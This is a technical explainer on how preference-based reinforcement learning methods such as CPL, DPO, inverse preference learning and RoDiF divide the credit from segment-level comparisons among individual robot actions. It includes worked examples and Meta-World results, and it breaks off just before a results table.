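# Credit assignment from segment-level comparisons to individual robot actions

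## What does a comparison of two robot segments tell a learner?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot, or any other agent that acts in steps, on people's judgments of which of two behaviors is better. The person judging doesn't need a formula for good behavior or the skill to control the robot by hand. They usually compare two segments, which are stretches of consecutive states and actions cut from the robot's recorded behavior, short enough to watch in one go. A whole episode is called a trajectory. The judgment is called a segment comparison, with the preferred segment called the winner and the other the loser.

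A person might watch two recordings of a simulated robot arm learning to open a drawer and prefer the first. Each recording is 64 steps long, the length Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) used for this task in *Contrastive Preference Learning*. The action at each step consists of four numbers, three for the displacement of the hand and one for the gripper, so the two recordings contain 2 × 64 × 4 = 512 action numbers. The person's choice provides at most one bit of information. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) gives this limit for any pairwise comparison and adds that an expert demonstration is far more informative. The choice provides a full bit only if both options were equally likely to be chosen. If the learner could already predict the winner with 95 percent confidence, the choice provides less than a third of a bit on average.

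Suppose that in the first recording the hand goes straight to the handle, loses its grip once, and then pulls the drawer half open. In the second, it wanders above the table and makes a clean grasp just before the recording stops. The person is right to prefer the first, but the learner can't tell from that preference that the lost grip was a mistake or that the clean grasp was a good action.

Credit assignment means working out how much each action contributed to the verdict on the whole segment. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes it as a general challenge of learning from trajectory comparisons. Some methods avoid the problem by asking an expert which of two actions is better in a given state. The survey notes that the expert then has to know the long-term outcome of each action. Few people could say whether a robot's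 hand should have moved slightly more to the left at step 17.

### Rewards, values and advantages

A state is the robot's situation at one step: where the hand is, how far the gripper is open, where the drawer handle is. An action is what the robot does next, here the four numbers. The policy is the function in training; for each state it gives a probability distribution over actions. A reward is a number that scores one step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. (Many methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1. The examples here leave it out.)

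The value of a state is the average return a given policy would collect from that state on. The advantage of an action is how much better or worse it is than what the policy would do on average in the same state. Suppose every step earns a reward of −1 until the drawer is open, and a perfect policy would need ten more steps. Under that policy, the state has a value of −10. An action that brings the hand one step nearer earns −1 and leads to a state with a value of −9. The total is −10, so the action's advantage is zero. An action that takes the hand one step farther away also earns −1 but leads to a state with a value of −11. The total is −12, so its advantage is −2, which accounts for the wasted step and the step needed to undo it. Both actions earn the same immediate reward, but their advantages differ. Under an optimal policy, no action has an advantage above zero.

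### How a difference in scores becomes a probability

People are inconsistent, so most methods treat the verdict as a matter of probability. The standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It gives the two segments scores S1 and S2 and sets

P(first wins) = exp(S1) / (exp(S1) + exp(S2)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S1 − S2)))

If the first segment scores 3 and the second 2, the difference is 1 and the first wins with probability 0.73. Scores of 103 and 102 give the same result, because only the difference counts. A difference of 3 gives 0.95, and a difference of 0 gives 0.5. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave the actual winner, so if that probability was 0.73, the loss is 0.31.

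In nearly all of this work, a segment's score is a sum of step scores. The literature has two main accounts of what these step scores represent, which differ in how they assume people compare segments.

### Partial return and regret

Under the partial-return model, people prefer the segment with the higher score S, which is the sum of the rewards inside it. Hejna and colleagues use a small example to show that this sum can miss progress toward a goal. In their example, the only reward is one point for reaching the goal, and two segments both fall short of it, one moving toward the goal and the other away. Both sums are zero, so the model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either segment, but almost everyone would prefer the one moving toward the goal.

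Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed the regret model instead: people prefer the segment that departs less from optimal behavior. The regret of a segment adds up, over its steps, how far each action falls short:

regret = Σ [V(s) − Q(s, a)] = −Σ A(s, a)

Here V(s) is the value of the state under an optimal policy, Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards, and A = Q − V is the advantage. The score S is the negative of the regret. In the earlier example with a penalty of one point per step, two four-step segments that each start ten steps from the finish both have a partial return of −4. If one advances at every step and the other retreats at every step, their regrets are 0 and 8. Under the partial-return model, each segment again has a 0.5 probability of being preferred.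 Under the regret model, the advancing segment's probability is above 0.999.

When an action always has the same effect, the values of the intermediate states cancel, and the sum reduces to V(start) − (rewards inside + V(end)). Regret is then partial return with a correction for where the segment begins and ends. This correction can change which segment ranks higher. Knox and colleagues describe one car that speeds toward a brick wall in a recording that stops just before the crash, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because it has lost no points yet and the second has lost a few, but the second car has the lower regret.

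The choice between the models affects how much credit assignment remains after a learner has recovered every step score. If the scores are rewards, the learner must still work out which actions led to the high rewards, whereas advantages directly identify which actions to repeat.

In a study by Knox and colleagues, the regret model described people's preferences better than the partial-return model, but neither predicted individual choices well. The researchers recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost a little, depending on the road surface and on coins and roadblocks along the way. The subjects then compared pairs of route segments. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects remained.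 On preferences held back from fitting, the regret model had a mean loss of 0.57 and the partial-return model 0.62, while giving each option a probability of one half yields 0.69. The regret model therefore gave people's actual choices a probability of about 0.57 on (geometric) average, and the partial-return model about 0.54.

The researchers also learned better reward functions from these preferences with the regret model than with the partial return model, mainly when data were scarce. With the larger training sets, both models led to near-optimal play. The researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to help the partial return model, so the comparison was not biased against it.

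Still, this was a small grid world whose rules the subjects had just learned. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) object that a person may not know the optimal policy and so cannot estimate a departure from it. In their own model, the person only has to guess how the policy shown would continue after the segment ends. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is weaker when the labeler has little expertise.

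People's answers also depend on what the researcher tells them to look for. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained some subjects to judge by partial return and others by regret, and both groups then followed their model more closely than untrained subjects did. Only the partial-return training carried over to comparisons from a new game, perhaps because regret is harder to compute and the subjects were tired. Changing the question's wording helped in some settings but not in others. So it seems wrong to ask which model is true of people without also asking what instructions they received.

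### With a reward model and without

A two-phase method first fits a reward model, usually a neural network that assigns a number to each state and action, so that the segments people prefer have higher total rewards. It then runs reinforcement learning on those rewards. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes the version that Paul Christiano and coauthors introduced in 2017, which alternates between the two phases. The robot gathers experience, a person compares segments of it, and the updated reward model guides the next round. The fitting step has hardly changed since, and *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) still starts from the same Bradley-Terry formula over summed rewards.

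A method that trains a reward model and then applies reinforcement learning has to assign credit twice. The reward model first splits a judgment on 64 steps into 64 rewards, one for each step. Reinforcement learning must then trace each reward back to the earlier actions that made it possible. Hejna and colleagues blame this second task for the noisy gradients and unstable training in that phase.

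A direct method trains the policy on the comparisons without first fitting a reward model. Contrastive preference learning (CPL), a direct method proposed by Hejna and colleagues, scores a segment by the sum of its actions' log-probabilities under the policy. This score is based on the regret model, because in a standard variant of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness in the policy, an action's log-probability under the optimal policy is proportional to its advantage. When learning from camera images, CPL trained 2.1 million parameters in 10.2 hours, while P-IQL, a two-phase baseline that fits a reward to the comparisons and then applies implicit Q-learning to recorded data, needed 9.6 million parameters and 16.5 hours on the same type of graphics card.

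*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) lists CPL among several direct methods that "implicitly avoid the reward assignment problem". This is true of rewards, since these methods have none to assign, but they must still divide credit for the result of a comparison among the steps in each segment. A segment's score is still a sum over 64 steps, and a comparison constrains only the difference between two such sums, so many different sets of step scores fit it equally well. In a direct method, this division of credit also changes the policy directly, because raising an action's score makes the robot more likely to take it, whether or not the action had anything to do with why the segment was preferred.

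### Meta-World and the simulated labeler

Many experiments on these methods use Meta-World, a collection of 50 manipulation tasks for one simulated Sawyer arm. The tasks include opening the drawer, pressing a button, opening a door, and picking up an object and placing it. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) documents the details. All the tasks share the four-number action and an observation of 39 numbers, which cover the hand, the gripper and up to two objects at the current and previous steps, plus the position of the goal. An episode lasts at most 500 steps in the version that *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) uses. A segment of 64 steps is about an eighth of that, and can easily end before anything decisive happens. The usual measure of a trained policy is its success rate, the share of episodes in which the arm completes the task.

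Each task also comes with a hand-written reward for every step, and the benchmark has two versions of these rewards. In the newer version, the reward ranges from 0 to 10 and reaches 10 when the arm has solved the task. In the older version, the reward for picking up and placing an object reaches about 1,200. McLean and colleagues found that one algorithm, trained on ten tasks at once, succeeded 26.2 percent of the time with the older rewards and 73.6 percent with the newer ones. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the set-ups match.

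The built-in reward lets researchers test methods without human labelers. Lee and colleagues' basic simulated labeler, the oracle, adds up the true rewards in each segment and picks the larger sum. This is the partial-return model without noise, and it has the same weakness. An arm that hovers beside the handle for 64 steps can beat one that crosses the table toward it, if the reward is higher near the handle. Lee and colleagues also built less perfect labelers. One picks the winner at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, one gives the wrong answer a tenth of the time, one puts more weight on the last steps, one skips pairs in which neither segment earns much reward, and one declares some pairs tied. The two algorithms they tested often did poorly when some labels could be wrong.

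Hejna and colleagues wanted labels that follow the regret model, which required values as well as rewards. For each task, they recorded 2,500 episodes of a mediocre policy (in the drawer task it succeeded in 60 percent of them) and cut segments from the recordings at random. They then trained a separate policy to 100 percent success with soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and took the values from it. To score each segment, they used the shortcut for whole segments, which needs only the rewards inside the segment and the values of its first and last states, instead of adding up the advantages of its 64 actions. Even with the true reward and a fully successful policy, they had no dependable score for single actions, because accurate advantages were hard to estimate across the recorded data and several estimation methods that are equivalent in theory disagreed in practice.

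## How does a direct method turn one comparison into a change to every action?

CPL uses a simple rule to divide the result of each comparison among the steps of a segment, which we can see by deriving its loss and differentiating it.

### From advantages to log-probabilities

The derivation starts from the regret model's score for a segment, the sum of its actions' optimal advantages, now with a discount factor γ:

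S = Σ γ^t A*(s_t, a_t)

Here t counts the steps from the start of the segment. Nobody knows the advantages A*, so Hejna and colleagues use an identity from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the variant that also rewards randomness. At each step the policy π earns r(s, a) − α log π(a|s), where the temperature α sets the size of the bonus for randomness. The best policy under this objective does not always take the best action. Instead, an action's probability grows exponentially with its expected return Q*:

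π*(a|s) = exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s)) / α) = exp(A*(s, a) / α)

Taking logarithms gives A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s).

Suppose a state offers two actions with Q* values of 2 and 1, and α is 1. The value V* is log(e² + e¹), about 2.31, which exceeds both because it includes the bonus. The advantages are then −0.31 and −1.31, and the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, which add up to one as they should. Even the better action has a negative advantage here; without the bonus it would be zero. (For continuous actions, such as the four numbers of the Meta-World arm, π is a probability density and can exceed one, so the logarithm can also be positive.)

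Substituting the identity into the score, and the score into the Bradley-Terry probability P of the verdict, gives the CPL loss:

S = α Σ γ^t log π(a_t|s_t)

L = −log P = log(1 + exp(−(S_win − S_lose)))

A direct method trains the policy itself instead of training a network to predict the advantages and deriving a policy from it afterwards. A function can only be an optimal advantage function if exp(A/α) adds up to one over all the actions in every state, which is very hard to enforce on a neural network with continuous actions. A policy meets this condition automatically because it is a probability distribution. The condition also prevents the advantages from all shifting by the same amount. Without it, adding 5 to the advantage of every action would leave the difference in score between two segments of equal length unchanged, so no comparison of such segments could rule out the change.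 Log-probabilities can't shift this way because the probabilities must still add up to one.

Hejna and colleagues prove that any policy π that CPL produces is optimal for some reward function. The proof uses α log π as the reward. Any other policy then loses, in each state, an amount proportional to its divergence from π, so π is the best policy for that reward. Whether this is the reward the person had in mind depends on the comparisons and on a regularizer that CPL adds to its loss. The formula also has no term for the policy that recorded the segment, which some relabeling methods try to account for.

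In the Meta-World version, the policy is a Gaussian with fixed variance, the discount is 1 and the temperature is 0.1. The log-probability of an action is minus the squared distance between the recorded action and the one the network proposes, so a segment's score is −0.1 times the sum of 64 squared distances. Training on a comparison reduces the total squared distance between the network's proposals and the winning segment's actions, relative to the total for the losing segment.

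### One-step segments: direct preference optimization

Developers of language models know a close relative of this loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a model that should earn a high reward r(x, y) for its response y to a prompt x without drifting far from a reference model. They measure the drift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical, and multiply it by a constant β. The best policy is

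π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x), and since both responses answer the same prompt, the Z term cancels when one subtracts their rewards. The loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

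where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and w and l mark the winning and losing responses.

Hejna and colleagues show that this is CPL for one-step segments that start in the same state. If the episode ends after one action, there is no later value, so the advantage is the reward minus the value of the starting state. Both options share that state, so its value cancels and the regret model reduces to comparing rewards. Replacing the plain bonus for randomness with a reference policy changes the advantage to α log(π/π_ref), and the two losses become identical. Each option is a single action, so there is no credit to divide.

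A response is, of course, a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeat the derivation with each token as an action and find that

sum of rewards = V*(start) + Σ β log(π/π_ref)

The starting value cancels because both responses begin from the same prompt, and no value remains at the end because both run to completion. Robot segments usually begin in different places and stop in the middle of the task. If people judged them by partial return, the difference between two segments would still include the values at both ends, and the loss would wrongly attribute those values to the actions. The regret model avoids this problem because advantages already account for where a segment begins and ends. CPL can therefore compare any two segments only by assuming that people judge by regret.

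### The same factor for every action

Gradient descent on the CPL loss changes the policy's parameters in the direction

(1 − P) α [ Σ γ^t ∇log π(a_t|s_t) over the winner − Σ γ^t ∇log π(a_t|s_t) over the loser ]

The gradient ∇log π is the direction that raises an action's log-probability fastest, so the update makes the winning segment's actions more likely and the losing segment's actions less likely. The factor 1 − P is the probability that the policy gave to the wrong verdict. It is 0.5 if the policy gave both verdicts equal probability, 0.05 if it predicted the correct verdict with 95 percent confidence, and 0.95 if it predicted the wrong one with the same confidence.

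This factor is useful for deciding which comparisons to learn from. *Direct Preference Optimization* derives the same weighting for whole responses and reports that language models can degenerate without it. But the factor depends only on the two sums, so it multiplies the gradients of all 128 actions in a pair of 64-step segments by the same amount. Dividing each sum by the segment's length, as some losses for whole trajectories do, rescales the factor but keeps it equal for all the steps of a segment.

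Only the discount and the size of an action's own gradient can make one step count for more than another. With a discount of 0.99, the last of 64 steps weighs 0.53 times as much as the first, regardless of what happened in either. Hejna and colleagues set the discount to 1 in their experiments, which removes this difference.

For a Gaussian policy with mean μ and standard deviation d, the derivative of the log-probability of a recorded action a with respect to the mean is (a − μ)/d², so the update is larger the farther the action lies from what the policy would have done. This distance measures how unusual the action was, which may be unrelated to the verdict. A harmless twitch can produce as large an update as a sudden correction that saves the grasp. Hejna and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 when they recorded their episodes, so some actions in their data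 are unusual by chance.

Winning and losing actions also affect the mean differently. The pull toward a winning action fades as the mean approaches it, while the push away from a losing action grows as the mean retreats, and only the shared factor 1 − P counteracts that growth.

The same division occurs when people label single segments. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) uses summed log-ratios, log(π/π_ref), for continuous control tasks and adds labels that mark each segment as safe or unsafe. The safety label also applies to the whole sum. If a segment is labeled unsafe because the robot hit something at the end, training lowers the probability of the careful moves before the collision as well as the move that caused it.

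### A worked example with three steps

In this example, a policy's action is a single number, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every state. The temperature and discount are both 1. The winning segment's actions are 0.5, 0.2 and 1.0, and the losing segment's are 0.5, 0.2 and −1.0. The person chose the winning segment because of its third action, and the first two actions were fine in both segments.

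Both segments have a summed log-probability of −3.40, because 1.0 and −1.0 are equally far from the mean. The policy therefore assigns the verdict a probability of 0.5, and the factor is 0.5. Each winning action pulls the mean in its state toward it by 0.5 times the action, and each losing action pushes the mean away by 0.5 times the action. The table shows the result of one update with a step size of 1, assuming the policy can adjust its mean in each state separately.

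| Step | Winner's action | Loser's action | Change if both are in the same state | Change in the winner's state if states differ | Change in the loser's state if states differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −1.0 | +1.00 | +0.50 | +0.50 |

If the two segments pass through the same states, the loss assigns all the credit to the action that decided the comparison. The contributions of the first two steps cancel, and the mean at the third step moves from 0 to 1. That change alone raises the probability of the verdict from 0.5 to 0.88.

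If the states differ, none of the updates cancel. The update at the third step is still right in both segments, but the method now treats the loser's first two actions as mistakes. In the loser's first state, where 0.5 was a good action, the mean has moved to −0.25. The probability of the person's choice rises to 0.78, but about 22 percent of the new gap between the scores comes from actions that did not affect that choice.

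The cancellation requires a matching state, and matches must be very rare. In Hejna and colleagues' experiments, the arm's starting position and the goal vary between episodes, and each segment begins at a random moment. But a real policy is a single network, so it cannot adjust its mean in each state separately. If it treats two states as similar, an upward push in one and a downward push in the other will largely cancel. The actual effect should lie between the two cases in the table, depending on the network and the data.

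In the earlier drawer example, the preferred segment contains a lost grip and the other segment contains a clean grasp. CPL raises the probability of the actions that lost the grip and lowers the probability of the clean grasp. It scales both changes by the same factor that it applies to the useful pull on the handle.

### What happens over many comparisons

A large set of comparisons can correct much of this. Clean grasps should appear more often in winners than in losers, while harmless movements should appear about equally in both, so the pushes on them balance out. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this in *From r to Q* with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, which they trained with DPO on comparisons of complete summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry level to management.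 The model's log-ratios changed mostly at the altered words, although no training label had marked individual words.

This is encouraging, but it is based on a few examples that the researchers judged by eye. Competing summaries also share a prompt, unlike robot segments. The researchers note that their reading of the policy as a Q-function does not generally hold in continuous spaces, and robot actions are usually continuous.

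The winner's actions do not always become more likely. The loss depends only on the difference between the two sums, so both can fall as long as the loser's falls faster. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues explain why this is common. The average of β log(π/π_ref) over the actions the reference policy would take is −β times the KL divergence between the two policies. It starts at zero and turns negative as soon as the policy changes. If the reference policy has learned to imitate the winners, the winners' actions must lose probability on average. They found the same pattern with CPL on a simulated bin-picking task: log-probabilities fell when training began with behavior cloning and rose when it did not. A comparison raises the winner's actions only relative to the loser's, and when both lose probability, it goes to actions that may appear in neither recording.

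### Spreading the verdict through a Q-function

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, also do without a reward model, but they keep a value function. They assume that people judge by partial return, and they use the fact that, for a fixed policy, every reward function corresponds to exactly one Q-function. Since Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, one can solve for the reward:

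r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the states the action may lead to. In the earlier example, ten steps from the finish, a move closer has a Q of −10 and leads to a state with value −9, and a move away has a Q of −12 and leads to a state with value −11. The implied reward is −1 for both moves, but the Q-values already show which one to repeat.

The algorithm alternates between two updates. It adjusts Q so that the implied rewards, summed over each segment, fit the comparisons, then refits V to the new Q-values on the recorded data. The policy learns by imitating recorded actions, each weighted by exp((Q − V)/α). When the temperature α is 1, the move closer gets a weight of 1 and the move away gets 0.14.

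The comparison loss still spreads credit equally across a segment, since it applies the same upward factor to every implied reward in the winner. But the later stages treat actions individually. When a state's value rises, the Q-values of the actions leading to it must also rise to keep their implied rewards the same, so credit can pass back to earlier actions. The policy also never moves away from an action just because it appeared in a losing segment. A clean grasp in a losing segment can still receive a large weight if Q has learned a high value for it. This is an advantage over the CPL update, though Q is still learned from the same segment-level comparisons.

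The drawback is a less stable target. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect comparisons between segments of equal length, but it does change Q, which can then grow without limit. Hejna and Sadigh therefore penalize large implied rewards. Without the penalty, the score on a can-moving task learned from mixed-quality demonstrations fell from 57.6 to 13.8. CPL needs no such penalty against constant shifts, because probabilities must add up to one. In Hejna and Sadigh's method, the implied reward also shifts while the policy is learning, which they name as the method's main limitation.

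Inverse preference learning matched or outperformed a two-phase baseline with the same reinforcement learning algorithm on six of eight benchmark datasets with human preferences, and its results varied less between runs. Further tests in Meta-World used simulated verdicts based on partial return. On the button task, inverse preference learning succeeded 53.3 percent of the time with 500 comparisons, against 66.0 percent for the baseline, but 90.2 percent with 4,000 comparisons, against 78.3 percent. On the drawer task, the two methods were within a few percentage points at both sizes. These results show that a separate reward network isn't necessary. They are weaker evidence about credit assignment, because the baseline also divides each verdict equally over step rewards and relies on a value function to trace them back.

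### Pairing the steps by their position

Another option is to break up the sum and give every step its own verdict. Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, do this for diffusion policies, which produce an action by starting from random numbers and removing noise over a fixed number of rounds. They treat these rounds and the robot's movements as a single decision process, which lets them compute the log-probability of an action as a sum over the rounds. For two actions in the same state, they arrive at the DPO loss. Since labeling single actions would be too laborious, they extend the loss to whole trajectories by assuming that each step of the winner is likely to be better than the loser's step at the same time index:

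L = −Σ log σ(D_t)

D_t is the log-ratio of the winner's action at step t minus that of the loser's action, with the difference multiplied by β. This turns one comparison of two T-step trajectories into T comparisons, one for each pair of steps.

The idea comes from image generation. In *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) made a similar assumption about the rounds in which a model turns noise into a picture. They did so partly because training on all 20 to 50 rounds at once would have taken more than 100 gigabytes of graphics memory. CPL has a milder form of this problem because its loss also needs the whole segment at once.

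With separate terms, each pair of steps has its own factor, 1 − σ(D_t). The three-step example suggests that this makes credit assignment worse. When the states differ, the initial policy is the reference and β is 1, the first update is the same as CPL's, because all the factors start at 0.5. After that update, the factors are 0.44, 0.49 and 0.27, so the two harmless steps have larger factors than the decisive one. In CPL, all three have fallen to 0.22. CPL can fit the verdict through the third step alone, after which it changes the other two very little. The step-by-step loss keeps updating the policy at each pair until the policy favors the winner's action there as well.

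Suppose two 64-step segments reach for a drawer handle equally well, but in one of them the gripper closes a moment too early and slips. The person prefers the other segment. Only the pair of steps with the bad grasp reflects the reason. If the actions in the other 63 pairs are equally good, the probability that the winner's action is better should be 0.5 for each pair, yet the loss treats the winner's action as better in all of them. The problem gets worse if the winner's hand arrives five steps later, because the loss then compares closing the gripper in one recording with moving forward in the other.

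The theory also has a gap. Vatsa and colleagues derive their loss for two actions in the same state, where the value of the state cancels, but the states differ along two trajectories. With a penalty of one point per step, a perfect action twelve steps from the finish has a Q-value of −12, while a wasted move nine steps from the finish has a Q-value of −11, so comparing Q-values would favor the wasted move. The loss avoids this particular error because it uses only log-ratios, which correspond to advantages (0 for the perfect action and −2 for the wasted move), but it still requires the winning trajectory to have the higher advantage at every step.

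The full RoDiF method is more tolerant than this basic loss because it adds up soft votes from every step of every comparison and allows a chosen share of them to disagree with the label. Vatsa and colleagues designed this for mistaken labels and tested it by reversing whole comparisons. In principle, it could also tolerate some harmless steps that the pairing has labeled wrongly, but it cannot distinguish these from steps where the label is right and the policy still has to change.

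For some preferences the assumption is reasonable. If a person wants the robot to pass an obstacle on the left, much of the winning path differs from the losing one in the desired direction. Vatsa and colleagues' five simulated tasks are mostly of this kind. The preferences concern which side to pass on, which target a block should go to, whether to push a box from the inside, and in what order to sort or stack blocks. With correct labels, the share of runs that passed on the preferred side rose from 20 to 88 percent, and the share with the preferred stacking order rose from 26 to 52 percent. Ten pairs of trajectories were enough to reach 76 percent on the pushing task. The basic step-by-step loss did about as well as the full method when all the labels were correct, but none of the five preferences depends on a single bad grasp.

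## When do segment comparisons determine the worth of a single action?

A single comparison can't distinguish a decisive grasp from the harmless movements around it, but many comparisons sometimes can, provided the same action appears alongside different ones. If people prefer segments with a clean grasp whether the approach was slow or fast, the grasp probably deserves the credit. But if clean grasps only ever follow slow approaches, no number of comparisons will show whether people liked the grasp or the approach.

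### Four actions and two comparisons

In this example, each segment has two steps. In the first state, the robot can choose a good action g or a bad action b. In the second, it can choose n or m, which are equally good. The learner has none of this information. The letters also stand for the actions' scores, and the discount and temperature are both 1.

People prefer the segment {g, n} to {b, m} 88 percent of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 0.88 corresponds to a score difference of log(0.88/0.12), or about 2, so

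(g − b) + (n − m) = 2

The data determine only the sum of g − b and n − m, which is 2. The true values are 2 and 0, but 0 and 2, or 5 and −3, would fit equally well. If a CPL policy starts by giving every action the same probability, it will settle on 1 and 1, because the update multiplies both steps by the same factor. It then chooses n over m 73 percent of the time, although neither is better.

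Now swap the neutral actions. If {g, m} also beats {b, n} 88 percent of the time, then

(g − b) − (n − m) = 2

Adding the two equations gives g − b = 2, and subtracting them gives n − m = 0. If {g, m} had instead lost to {b, n} 88 percent of the time, the results would have been g − b = 0 and n − m = 2, and all the credit would have gone to n.

Estimating the percentages requires repeated verdicts on each pair of segments. With 100 verdicts per pair, the estimate of g − b has a standard error of about 0.2, small enough to distinguish a difference of 2 from 0. One verdict per pair shows only that the segment containing g won both comparisons.

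The equations don't determine the levels of the scores, but CPL's rule that probabilities must sum to one does. If g and b are the only options, a difference of 2 means probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. With the first comparison alone, the rule doesn't determine how the 2 is split between the states, because the probabilities can sum to one under any split.

### The comparison matrix

Hejna and colleagues write the general case as a matrix X, with a row for each comparison and a column for each state-action pair. The entry is γ^t if the pair occurs at step t of the winner, −γ^t if it occurs at step t of the loser, and 0 if it occurs in neither. Multiplying a row by the list of log-probabilities gives the difference between the two segments' scores, apart from the temperature. The two comparisons above become:

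| Comparison | g | b | n | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {g, n} against {b, m} | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| {g, m} against {b, n} | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The loss depends on the policy only through these products, so changing the log-probabilities has no effect on the loss if every product stays the same. These changes form the null space of X. If X had only its first row, the null space would include adding 1 to g and m and subtracting 1 from b and n, which moves credit from one step to the other. The second row rules that out. The remaining changes shift g and b by the same amount, or n and m by the same amount. Each state's action probabilities must sum to one, which excludes both shifts as long as the states offer no other actions.

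A learner that gathers its own experience can collect the missing rows, while one with a fixed set of recordings cannot. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat credit assignment as a regression on such rows, whose entries count how often each trajectory visits a state-action pair. Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the possible step rewards, draws two samples from it, runs the best policy for each, and has a person compare the results. Where the credit is still uncertain, the two samples tend to differ, so the new comparison is likely to be informative. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that the algorithm's average shortfall disappears in the long run.

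For a robot, there are far too few independent rows to determine each step's score. Hejna and colleagues' sparse dataset has 20,000 segments of 64 steps, each used in one comparison, which gives 10,000 rows for up to 1.28 million step scores (fewer where segments overlap). Their dense dataset compares every pair of 2,500 segments, which gives 3.1 million rows for 160,000 step scores. At most 2,499 of those rows are independent, because each is the difference between two of the same 2,500 segments, and knowing how far A is ahead of B and B ahead of C also tells you how far A is ahead of C. Even exact values for all 3.1 million differences would give only each segment's total score, up to a shared constant, and not how that total divides among its 64 steps.

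The policy network has to supply the rest by treating similar states alike. If an action's score depends on a few dozen features, such as the distance to the handle and whether the gripper is closed, a few thousand independent equations may be enough. But these features must vary separately in the recordings. If the hand always slows down before it closes cleanly, speed and grip rise and fall together in every equation, and the learner can't separate their effects, as in the first comparison of {g, n} with {b, m}.

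### What unlimited data would settle

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy from an unlimited number of comparisons. They assume that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula with regret as the score, that the policy can represent the optimal one, that some policy can reach every state, and that the data cover all possible segments.

The loss is lowest when the predicted probability of every verdict equals the true one. The learned score of a segment can then differ from the true score only by a constant shared by all segments. Summing over every possible last action of a segment removes the last step, because the probabilities of these actions sum to one under both the learned and true policies. The same equality therefore holds for segments one step shorter, and repeating the argument extends it to single actions. Intuitively, if two segments are identical until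 the last action, any difference in how often they win must come from that action.

With finite data and continuous actions, two recordings almost never share their first 63 steps. Each pair of segments also usually gets only one verdict, so the learner never observes a frequency like 88 percent.

Hejna and colleagues show what can go wrong in an example with one state and three actions. The data only compare the first action with the second, and each wins half the time. A policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 minimizes the loss, but so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which mostly takes the third action, even though nobody has judged it. If the first action wins every time, the loss keeps falling as the second action's probability approaches zero, and the implied advantages have no finite values. Hejna and colleagues extend the construction to many states by changing the recorded actions'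 log-probabilities along the null space and letting an unrecorded action in each state absorb the difference. With a third action, the sum-to-one rule no longer fixes the levels of g and b.

### Favoring the recorded actions

To keep the policy near the data, Hejna and colleagues multiply the loser's score by a number λ between 0 and 1:

L = −log σ(S_win − λ S_lose)

The Meta-World experiments set λ to 0.5. Raising both scores by the same amount has no effect on the plain loss, but it lowers the loss with λ at 0.5. Between two policies with the same difference in scores, the one that makes the recorded actions more likely therefore has the lower loss. In the three-action example, a comparison that the first action wins has a plain loss of 0.69 under both policies. With λ at 0.5 and the temperature at 1, the loss is 0.88 for the policy that chooses only the two recorded actions and 1.43 for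 the one that favors the third.

The new loss doesn't divide the credit any better. It still depends on the winning segment only through g + n and on the losing segment only through b + m, so it can't favor g over n. In the gradient, λ halves the push on every action in the losing segment, which reduces the penalty for a clean grasp as well as for a real mistake.

Pretraining with behavior cloning serves a similar purpose. The policy imitates all the recorded actions, good and bad, for the first 200,000 of its 500,000 training steps, then trains on the comparisons. Hejna and colleagues found that this pretraining helped in some cases and hurt in others.

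### Dense and sparse comparisons in Meta-World

CPL does surprisingly well given how little the comparisons determine. Hejna and colleagues tested it on six Meta-World tasks with the regret-based labels and 64-step segments described earlier. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over four training runs, for policies that take positions rather than camera images as input. For CPL and P-IQL, each figure is the peak of the averaged learning curve.

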